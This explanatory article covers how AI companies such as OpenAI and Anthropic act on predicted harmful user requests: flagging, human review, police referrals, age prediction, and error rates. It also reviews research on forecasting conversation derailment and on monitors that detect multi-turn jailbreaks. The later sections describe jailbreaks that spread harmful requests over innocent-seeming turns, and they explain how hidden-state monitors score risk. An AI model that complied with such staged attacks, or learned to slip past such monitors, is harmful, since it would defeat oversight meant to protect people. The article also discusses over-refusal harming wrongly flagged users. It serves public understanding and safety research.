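# Acting on Predicted Harmful Requests: Error Rates and Ethics

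## What does it mean to act on a predicted harmful request?

Acting on a predicted harmful request means treating a user differently because a system predicts that the user will ask for or do something harmful. Police forces and courts have used such forecasts for decades. Online platforms adopted them later, as did the companies behind AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These companies store what their users write, sometimes months of it, and use software to scan it for signs of danger. When the software finds some, it sets a flag, which marks a message, a conversation or a whole account as possibly dangerous. Anything the company does to the user because of the flag is an intervention, from giving a more careful answer to calling the police.

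Here are three hypothetical cases involving the same chatbot user. In the first, he asks for step-by-step instructions for making a poisonous gas at home. In the second, he writes for several days about wanting to hurt his coworkers, then asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. In the third, he has never mentioned violence and uses the chatbot to draft job applications, but his topics, his phrasing and the times he uses the chatbot resemble those of people who later asked for something harmful.

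The request for gas instructions is an actual request, one the user has already made, and the company can judge it by what an answer would provide. Full instructions would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so the chatbot can refuse without judging the man who asked. The job applicant has made no harmful request, so anything the company does to him rests on a predicted request, meaning a harmful request or act that a system expects from a user but that has not yet happened. The man who asks about cleaners falls in between. A careful parent might ask the same question, and only the man's history makes it look sinister. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such cases, in which a request that seems ordinary on its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, which may come from a different conversation.

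Specialists in violence prevention faced the same problem long before chatbots. In *Threat Assessment*, a paper for the US National Institute of Justice, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) distinguished making a threat from posing one. People make threats for many reasons, only some of which involve an intention or capacity to act. They wrote that many people who make threats pose none, and some who pose a threat never make one, so investigators who wait for a threat may neglect better evidence of risk. By that reasoning, the man with days of violent talk may be harmless, and the job applicant could still pose a threat despite his silence. This is a good argument for looking beyond the explicit request, but it also makes forecasting harder, because a chatbot company has little evidence except words.

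In practice, judging a request is hard to separate from predicting conduct. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, accepts that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about their intentions. It suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others, but it can help with others even if most senders mean ill, because those tasks could do little damage. Each answer therefore works as a policy towards everyone who might send the message, and setting that policy requires guessing how people will use the answer.

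That guess, however, is about everyone who might send the message, whereas a forecast is about one person. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same message would get the same treatment whoever sent it. This test becomes less useful as the context grows. Anthropic wants Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but to withhold the explanation from a user who adds that the knife is for killing his sister. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of that conversation, even if the user says he was joking or changes the subject. By then, the 1,000 imagined senders have all just mentioned killing a sister. With several days of history added, they would all closely resemble this user, so a policy for the group would amount to a forecast about him.

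### What a system may predict

The most common prediction is about the purpose of an ambiguous request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. This prediction is narrow because it covers one question and how its answer might be used.

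A system may also predict the next turns of a conversation. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score the conversation so far from 1 to 5 before writing each reply. An overtly harmful request scores 5, and the model declines it. A conversation heading in a "harmful direction" scores 3, and the model answers cautiously, although its rules do not yet call for a refusal. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of people who build hateful picture stories from images that look harmless individually, recommends a similar method for image generators. The provider keeps the user's inputs in order and assesses their combined meaning before generating the next picture. It can then block the request and end the session before the story is complete. The next few messages would often reveal a mistaken prediction, but ending the session prevents the user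 from sending them.

What a user does outside the chat is much harder to check. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff then assess, among other things, whether a user "may carry out an act of violence". The staff read text, but any violence would happen elsewhere, perhaps months later, and the company might never hear of it.

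Finally, a system may predict a trait that stands in for risk, most clearly age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the age of the account, the usual hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about and explains that the estimate can override a date of birth given at sign-up. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, the account gets less graphic violence and less sexual or romantic role-play, among other limits. The company uses age because it expects some content to be riskier for younger people. Unlike a prediction that someone will attack his colleagues, an age estimate can be checked against a document such as a passport.

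### What a wrongly flagged person loses

The mildest intervention is a cautious answer, in which the chatbot replies but leaves out details, tries to calm the user or points to a safer alternative. A wrongly flagged user loses some information but can often recover it by rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere, provided they notice that something is missing. This is why it matters that Anthropic asks Claude to make clear when it is not fully helping, even if it doesn't explain why. OpenAI's teen settings apply similar caution to the whole account. An adult can lift them with a live selfie or an identity document, which an outside firm, Persona, checks. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* observed that misjudged adults therefore have to hand over more personal details to correct the error.

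OpenAI first published its rules for model behaviour in May 2024, in *Introducing the Model Spec*. The defaults included assuming the best of users and asking clarifying questions when necessary. A question takes a little of the user's time and privacy, because he must explain himself to get what others get without explanation, but it gives him a chance to correct a wrong guess at once. *Useless but Safe? (2026)* measures how much help models give once it is clear that the purpose is harmless.

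A refusal leaves the user without any answer. If the request was harmless, it is an over-refusal. The user can usually try again or find another source, but a late answer may be useless to someone with an urgent problem. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

Ending a chat closes the whole conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that two of its models could do this in its consumer app, mainly because it could not rule out that such models have welfare of their own. Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user loses only that thread, and can open a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Under these rules,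 Claude mostly ends chats in response to a series of requests the user has actually made. A provider that ended chats based on predictions would cut off some people who had not asked for anything wrong.

A ban removes a user's access to the service. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Someone who relies on the chatbot for work loses a tool they need for their job. OpenAI accepts appeals, and a successful one restores access, but the user will have lost weeks of use while waiting.

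The company can reverse the actions described so far, but it can't take back a notice to a parent or chosen contact. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which a small team reviews signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm. The team contacts the parents if it sees acute distress, unless they have opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative to be notified. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person, and reviewers check the case before a notice goes out. The notice gives the general reason for concern and contains no transcript. OpenAI concedes that it may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. The user can explain afterwards, but the parent or friend will already have read the notice. Adults who named a contact have at least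 agreed to that risk in advance.

The most serious intervention is a referral, in which a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI refers users when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and its criteria can cover users who never mention a target, a method or a time. A wrongly referred person loses privacy from the state and may face questioning or a search. The company can tell the police that it made a mistake, but it can't control what they do in the meantime or what records they keep. Not referring a user can also be dangerous, as the public argument over OpenAI's handling of an account before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, showed.

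### How to count the errors

Suppose a company examines 1,000 conversations, 100 of which would lead to some specified harm if nobody stepped in. This 10% base rate is far higher than any chatbot company is likely to see, but it keeps the numbers easy to read. The company's system flags 170 conversations, with the following results.

| | Would lead to harm | Would not lead to harm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
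| Flagged | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a conversation or person that the system flags as dangerous but that would not have led to the harm. A false negative is one that would have led to the harm but that the system missed. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 80 of 170, or about 47%.

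People easily confuse the last two figures. More than half of these flags are wrong, although a false positive rate of 10% sounds as if nine in ten were right. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that are flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is more relevant to a user who has just lost an account. It also depends on the base rate, through Bayes' rule.

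No real company can fill in such a table completely. If it bans a flagged user and no attack follows, the ban may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned anything. The same uncertainty applies to every successful intervention against violence, whereas a company that wrongly guesses a user's age finds out as soon as the user shows an identity card.

The system in the example estimates a probability of harm for each conversation. When such an estimate concerns a person and a specified period, it is a risk score. The company must choose a threshold, the estimated probability above which it intervenes. If the table assumes a threshold of 30%, raising it to 60% might mean that the system flags only 60 conversations, 42 of them dangerous. False positives would fall from 90 to 18, but false negatives would rise from 20 to 58. With a threshold of 10%, the system might flag 250 conversations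 and catch 92 of the dangerous ones, but also produce 158 false positives. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, which takes better evidence or a better way of interpreting it. The company can, however, set a low threshold for asking a clarifying question and a high one for making a referral.

OpenAI has publicly favored false positives over missed cases in two situations. When it is unsure of a user's age, it applies the more protective settings and accepts that more adults will be placed in teen mode. For notices to parents, it acknowledged that it "might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger" and judged this better than staying silent. Despite this preference, the alerts can still fail. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reported on testers from the advocacy group Common Sense Media who posed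 as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. One, posing as a 13-year-old, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. Another wrote of needing a plan "to end it". No parent received an alert, even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The testers were not in danger, but a child who was could have sent the same messages.

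## How do AI companies act on predictions about their users?

OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Employees read her messages and the company banned her, but nobody told the police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and added milder interventions that begin earlier.

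### The Tumbler Ridge case

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Van Rootselaar spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence. An automated review system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

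The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to report her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence 16 days after the attack. She said the company had closed the account for a policy violation but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. A spokeswoman gave The Wall Street Journal a slightly different test, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The two tests could lead to different decisions, because someone who writes about shootings for days without naming a place or a date has revealed no plan but may still pose a considerable risk.

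OpenAI also told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes individuals and families. These harms fall mostly on users who were never going to hurt anyone, and their cases rarely make the news.

Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), they had also gone to the family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had apparently built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall. A referral would have let the police read her chats alongside what they knew about the guns and the earlier visits. They might then have acted, but they had already intervened more than once without preventing the attack,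 so it is hard to say what another warning would have changed.

After the ban, she created a second ChatGPT account, according to a federal court order described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. The new account started without the history that had alarmed OpenAI's staff. A ban without a referral to police can therefore make a dangerous user harder to notice, because the company loses track of her without having alerted anyone who could look for her.

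On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people, injured at least 25 and died at the school of an apparently self-inflicted injury. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police once it learned of the shooting. Its software had correctly flagged her first account, and the outcome depended on the threshold that people applied afterwards. The software failed to detect her second account.

O'Leary wrote that under the revised referral rules OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Both made these statements knowing what had happened afterward. Under the looser rules, OpenAI would also report other users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, and it has not said how many such accounts its staff had read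 by June 2025. Without that number, it is difficult to judge whether the original decision not to report the account was unreasonable given what the reviewers knew.

O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so at least some of it probably preceded the attack. A company that loosens its criteria could apply the new ones to accounts it has already banned. Van Rootselaar's account would have been an obvious one to review, but O'Leary did not mention such a review in her letter.

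Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI. When the province announced its lawsuit in September 2026, its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). A California judge has since ordered the release of the shooter's conversations that appear in the court filings (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), but the parties are still arguing over the complete logs. On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police.

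In its defense, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If those figures are right, the chatbot often responded cautiously, but OpenAI also had a long record of requests that its own model had refused. That record is evidence of what she actually asked for, so using it requires little forecasting. However, the totals do not separate violent requests from others or show how many came before the ban.

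OpenAI added that she complained about the newer, more careful answers, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. So stricter answers may send a dangerous user to a competitor, where OpenAI can't see what she writes.

### From flag to police report

OpenAI's process, as the company described it in April 2026, begins with software that scans what users write and how they behave. Some of the tools only recognize things already on a list. Hash-matching, for instance, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. The predictions come from classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which work through a case in steps before judging it. Both must interpret new sentences, so they will probably produce most of the wrong flags.

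OpenAI has trained staff read flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation or pass the case on. They have limited access to user data, inside secure systems. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the person meant.

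OpenAI sends a small share of cases to a more detailed investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. In violence risk assessment, using structured criteria usually means answering the same questions about every case, which makes assessors' judgments easier to compare. OpenAI has described this stage but has not listed the questions, so outsiders cannot test whether the answers predict violence.

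If the investigators conclude that there is an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Psychologists and other specialists help with difficult cases. OpenAI no longer requires the user to have discussed a target, a means and a time. Under a rule requiring all three, reviewers could search the text for them and would usually agree. The new criteria require an overall judgment of danger, and the dozen employees who read Van Rootselaar's posts could not agree on one. This makes the result depend more on who reviews the case, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for catching people who keep their plans to themselves.

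How a company acts on these predictions also depends on how many reviewers it has. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described "a small team" that reviews users who plan to harm others and can ban their accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

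The number of reviewers a company has can determine its threshold for flagging users in practice, regardless of its written policy. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and its software flags one in 10,000 of them each week, or 50,000 accounts. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each account can get through 240 in a 40-hour week, so the company needs about 208 reviewers to give every account a first look. If it has only 20, it must leave about nine in ten flagged accounts unread or raise the threshold so that the software flags far fewer.

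O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect violent activity. She also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, so that a referral would reach them quickly.

### Warning signs that follow the user

ChatGPT also adjusts its answers when a conversation looks dangerous. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. A model trained for the purpose writes a note when a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a note, how much history it should cover and how long it should remain in use.

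The notes are for cases like that of the man who wrote about hurting his coworkers and then asked which cleaners are dangerous to mix. If he asks about cleaners in a new chat, the question looks like one about household safety. A summary of the earlier chat would give ChatGPT a reason to withhold the details or try to calm him down.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. It measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response and reported these improvements:

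| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with the model GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The apparently large gains are hard to judge because OpenAI did not publish the rates it started from. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of conversations, or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, the model would still fail in 70% of conversations.

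The tests also provide little evidence about false positives, because every conversation in them was meant to be dangerous. OpenAI did check ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries don't noticeably worsen answers to everyday requests, such as for a recipe. But OpenAI gave no false positive rate for harmless conversations full of alarming material, such as a crime novelist's research or a nurse's questions about overdoses after a bad shift. False positives are probably more likely in these conversations than in ordinary chats.

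Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored higher for relevance (an average of 4.93 out of 5) than for factual accuracy (4.34). An inaccurate note could do more damage than a single bad answer because it can affect several later chats. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes about them.

### Stricter answers and ended chats

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced further measures that it planned to start introducing within weeks. ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting someone. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. In November,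 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced related interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, and it says it is still working on how to recognize them reliably. Fixation is especially hard to identify from text. A novelist may write about the same murder for weeks. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often have unwanted thoughts about hurting a relative and repeatedly seek reassurance about them, usually because the idea horrifies them. A system that counts violent messages could cut off both the novelist and the person with the disorder, who may be in real distress at the time.

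Anthropic's rules, by contrast, make ending a chat a last resort and forbid it when someone may be in imminent danger. The two policies do not directly conflict, since a person can fixate on violence without being about to commit it. But they reflect different guesses about how a conversation affects such a person. Ending the chat may help if talking feeds the fixation, but it also removes any chance for the chatbot to calm the user down or persuade him to call someone. OpenAI has published no evidence on which effect is larger.

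One of the October limits applies to all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, so OpenAI doesn't have to predict who might be dangerous. ChatGPT will say less about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, omitting even some details that other websites provide. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained the weapons. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and their communities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. Historians and journalists lose some convenience, as everyone does, but none of them comes under suspicion.

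### Limits for users who seem under 18

OpenAI is restricting practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when they show no sign of violent intent. It is also working to give anyone it predicts to be under 18 the stricter answers that adults receive only after warning signs. Users who are young, or who write like someone young, will then get some of the same stricter answers as adults with a history of violent talk.

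According to Constantin, OpenAI's age prediction system now keeps assessing new signals and moves users into the teen settings when the company thinks it appropriate. An adult could therefore use ChatGPT normally for months and then lose access to some answers because their habits changed. To regain access, they have to confirm their age through Persona, an age-checking firm.

OpenAI published no error rate for age prediction with the October measures. In August, when OpenAI began a global rollout of a dedicated teen version, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) noted that the technique still had limits. Even a low error rate would affect many people. If 300 million adults used the service and the system misjudged 1% of them, 3 million would get the teen settings. The true share may well be higher, since OpenAI deliberately applies those settings when it is unsure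 of a user's age.

A fair estimate of these errors would need a random sample of users whose ages OpenAI had confirmed independently of the prediction. Counting the adults who verify their age through Persona would miss adults mistaken for teenagers who accept the limits or stop using ChatGPT. It would also miss teenagers mistaken for adults, who have no reason to report the error.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. It is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. A teenager whose war story the system mistook for a fixation on violence could then have to explain it to their parents.

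### Two hundred referrals and one arrest in Brazil

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users. The rate could be this low because the threshold for referral is strict, because there are too few reviewers, or because credible threats are rare. The total alone is not enough to tell which.

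Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report covering the second half of 2026 in early 2027, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymized examples and relevant data, but has not committed to publishing counts of bans or ended chats, or error rates for age prediction. The most useful addition would be the number of referrals that police investigated and found groundless, though this would measure precision imperfectly because an investigation can miss a real plan or deter someone from carrying it out.

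OpenAI claimed that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to the authorities, he had written to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

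Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. That puts the start of his detention around June 20, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. The case is probably not one of the 200, although OpenAI used it to illustrate what its referrals achieve.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that he was writing fiction with the chatbot, that it had asked him leading questions, or that he had dropped the subject when it challenged him. They might equally show that he ignored every attempt to talk him out of it. A plan to kill a child is alarming whatever the chatbot answered, and if the danger was imminent, OpenAI had good reason to report it immediately. But it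 could have sent the full conversation at the same time or soon afterwards.

OpenAI has made a similar complaint in its own defense in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting and characterizing the shooter's conversations selectively, and it cites ChatGPT's refusals as context for her messages. If one side of a conversation can mislead a court in California, it can also mislead police in Brazil, who have to decide much faster and may already have a man in custody.

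## How well can a system forecast where a conversation is heading?

OpenAI has published no error rates for its forecasts about users, so the best evidence comes from academic tests on recorded conversations. The oldest tests concern arguments between people online. The best model in a 2025 comparison was right 71% of the time and raised a false alarm in about a third of the discussions that stayed civil. Newer systems for AI chats have much lower false alarm rates, but researchers measured those rates mostly on AI-written conversations.

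### Predicting personal attacks

The research began with Wikipedia's editors, who discuss changes to articles on public talk pages. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied whether the first comment and reply in a civil discussion already show that it will end in a personal attack. Only about 1% of comments on Wikipedia are antisocial, so they used software to find likely attacks among about 50 million conversations and paid people online to check them. They paired each conversation that ended in an attack with a civil one from the same talk page, so that a model could not succeed just by learning which topics, such as politics, lead to fights. This left 1,270 conversations, half of which ended in an attack.

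The forecaster saw the opening of both conversations in a pair and had to pick the one that would turn hostile. Guessing would be right half the time. A simple statistical model, which used signs of politeness and the type of opening remark, was right 61.6% of the time, and volunteers were right on 72% of a sample of 100 pairs. Discussions that opened with a blunt question or a sentence starting with "you" turned hostile more often. Greetings, thanks and tentative phrasing were more common in discussions that stayed civil. The test was easier than a moderator's job, because a moderator does not know in advance that exactly one of two discussions will end badly.

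*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) made the task more realistic with CRAFT, a model that follows a discussion and, after every comment, updates its estimate of whether the discussion will derail. CRAFT raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. One alarm counts as a prediction that the discussion will derail, so a long discussion gives the model many chances to raise a false alarm. On Wikipedia, CRAFT flagged 77.1% of the discussions that ended in an attack, but also 44.1% of those that did not. Its correct alarms came three comments before the attack on average, and more than half gave moderators at least three hours' warning.

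Later models are better, though not by much. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 of them on 19,578 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A discussion counted as derailed if a moderator removed its last comment for rudeness or hostility. The most accurate model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained for the task, was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CRAFT on the same data. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so today's strongest models might do better. But *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a powerful general model, predicted derailment too often and was less accurate than smaller models trained for the task.

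Tran and colleagues also found that in 15% of all the test discussions, the Gemma model first predicted an attack and then withdrew the prediction by the end. In 44% of these cases, the attack came anyway. A company that lifted a restriction as soon as its system's estimate fell would therefore often lift it too early.

People make different mistakes from the models. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read Reddit discussions one comment at a time, choosing after each comment whether to raise the alarm or reveal the next one. In their second round, they were about as accurate as the Gemma model, but they missed more attacks and raised false alarms in only 15.6% of civil discussions, against 36.2% for the model on the same sample. The sample contained only 84 discussions, so these percentages are rough.

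The volunteers seem to have been good at sensing when an argument was about to cool down. Excluding alarms raised just before the attack or the final comment, the model's estimate of the danger fell immediately after 61% of its own alarms but only 24% of the volunteers' alarms. Kim and colleagues then let the model delay its alarms. Whenever it is about to raise one, a language model writes ten possible next replies. If more than seven of them would bring the estimate back below the threshold, the system holds off until the next real comment.

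| Forecaster | Discussions | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAFT | Wikipedia | 66.5% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| CRAFT | Reddit | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 2 | Reddit | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 2 with waiting | Reddit | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Volunteers, second round | Reddit, 84 only | about 70% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

Waiting reduced false alarms by about as much as it reduced sensitivity, and because half the discussions in the test derail, accuracy hardly changed. In a real forum, where civil discussions greatly outnumber hostile ones, waiting would prevent many false alarms for each additional attack missed.

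### Forecasting when a chatbot will give harmful help

A chatbot company has an advantage over a forum moderator because it controls one side of the conversation. It can forecast when its own model is likely to comply with a harmful request, which is easier to define and check than whether the user will hurt someone.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, study jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help that its developer has told it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages, most of which look innocent. At each turn, SafeDream receives the conversation prefix, meaning everything up to and including the user's latest message but not the model's answer to it. The compliance point is the first turn at which the model gives a harmful answer, according to at least two of three automatic classifiers. The detection lead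 is the number of turns by which the first warning comes before that point:

detection lead = compliance turn − turn of first warning

If the model would first give harmful help on turn 6 and the warning comes on turn 4, the lead is 2 turns. A negative lead means the warning came after the model gave the help.

SafeDream works from the hidden states of the chatbot's model, the long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing text. From these it calculates a risk score for each turn. One turn is weak evidence, so the system keeps a running total, *G*, using a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting faults in production:

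*G* now = max(0, *G* before + risk this turn − normal risk)

Suppose three messages exceed the normal level of risk by 1, 1.5 and 2. The running total rises to 1, then 2.5, then 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the third message sets off an alarm, although none of the three would have done so alone. In a harmless chat, one odd message raises the total, but safer ones bring it back towards zero.

When the total is close to the threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns sixteen times, eight with messages drawn at random from known attacks and eight with messages from harmless chats. If the risk rises much more in the attack simulations, it raises the alarm early. This measures how easily an attacker could exploit the conversation from this point. It is weak evidence of whether this user is an attacker, because the simulated messages come from other people's conversations or from machines.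 A toxicology student could set off the alarm by reaching a point at which someone else might have made a harmful request.

The main test used XGuard-Train, a set of about 30,000 AI-generated attacks, along with harmless conversations on the same topics. Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with eight other methods. Two of these, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, are guard models that check each turn separately. Another, TARS, trains the chatbot's own model to resist attacks, so the researchers counted its refusals as warnings.

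| System | Detection lead, in turns | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | −0.53 | 72.6% | 22.4% |
| GuardReasoner | −0.18 | 61.9% | 14.7% |
| TARS | 0.38 | 85.4% | 5.9% |
| SafeDream | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |

SafeDream did about as well on two other sets of attacks, with leads of 1.20 and 1.06 turns and false positive rates of 6.6% and 8.0%. All of these results come from one chatbot model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by current standards.

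SafeDream's lead also depends heavily on what counts as harmful help. If one classifier flagging a response is enough, the compliance point comes earlier, and the lead on the main test falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53, meaning the average warning comes about a turn and a half after that point. SafeDream still warned earlier than the four other systems in this comparison, so the ranking is more reliable than the claim that it warns before any harm.

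### Early signs inside the model

Two other systems also use hidden states, but they forecast only how the model will continue its current answer to a request the user has already made. Their flags are therefore weak evidence about what the user will ask next.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that runs while the model writes. It estimates whether a harmful passage will begin within the next 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines this estimate with two other scores. One lowers the total when the answer shows signs of being safe and supportive. The other raises the total when the answer drifts away from what a safe answer to the same request would look like. The supportive score helps because good advice about a crisis can resemble dangerous advice, and adding it made AERIC much better at recognizing harmful advice.

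To measure this, the researchers paired harmful answers with harmless ones and calculated how often the monitor gave the harmful one the higher score. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time. On a set of conversations whose harm depends on context, AERIC was right for about 71% of pairs with one chatbot model and 72% with another. On a set of harmful and harmless advice, the figures were 86% and 83%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model that also checks text as it appears, scored 68% and 82%.

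The early-warning test used only harmful requests, so it could not measure a false positive rate. The researchers instructed the chatbot's model to answer without refusing. On one set of 320 requests, AERIC raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of 64% of one model's answers and 47% of the other's, compared with 11% and 33% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Some of AERIC's advantage may come from a lower threshold, because the researchers set its threshold to flag up to 10% of safe answers in separate data, while the other guards used their default settings.

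With the first of the two models, nine in ten of these alarms came within the first eight tokens, before the answer could contain much, so AERIC's alarms may have been based largely on the request itself.

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a model's hidden states just after the first token of its answer to try to predict whether the whole answer will be harmful. Their system selects the numbers in those states that best separate harmful answers from harmless ones, groups those that rise and fall together, and passes the result to a small classifier. On five sets of risky prompts, ForeSight had F1 scores between 64 and 79 with the model Llama-3.1-8B, where F1 combines precision and sensitivity into a score out of 100. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model that saw the request and the first ten tokens of the answer, scored between 49 and 69. Signs of a harmful answer therefore seem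 to appear in a model's hidden states before they are visible in its text.

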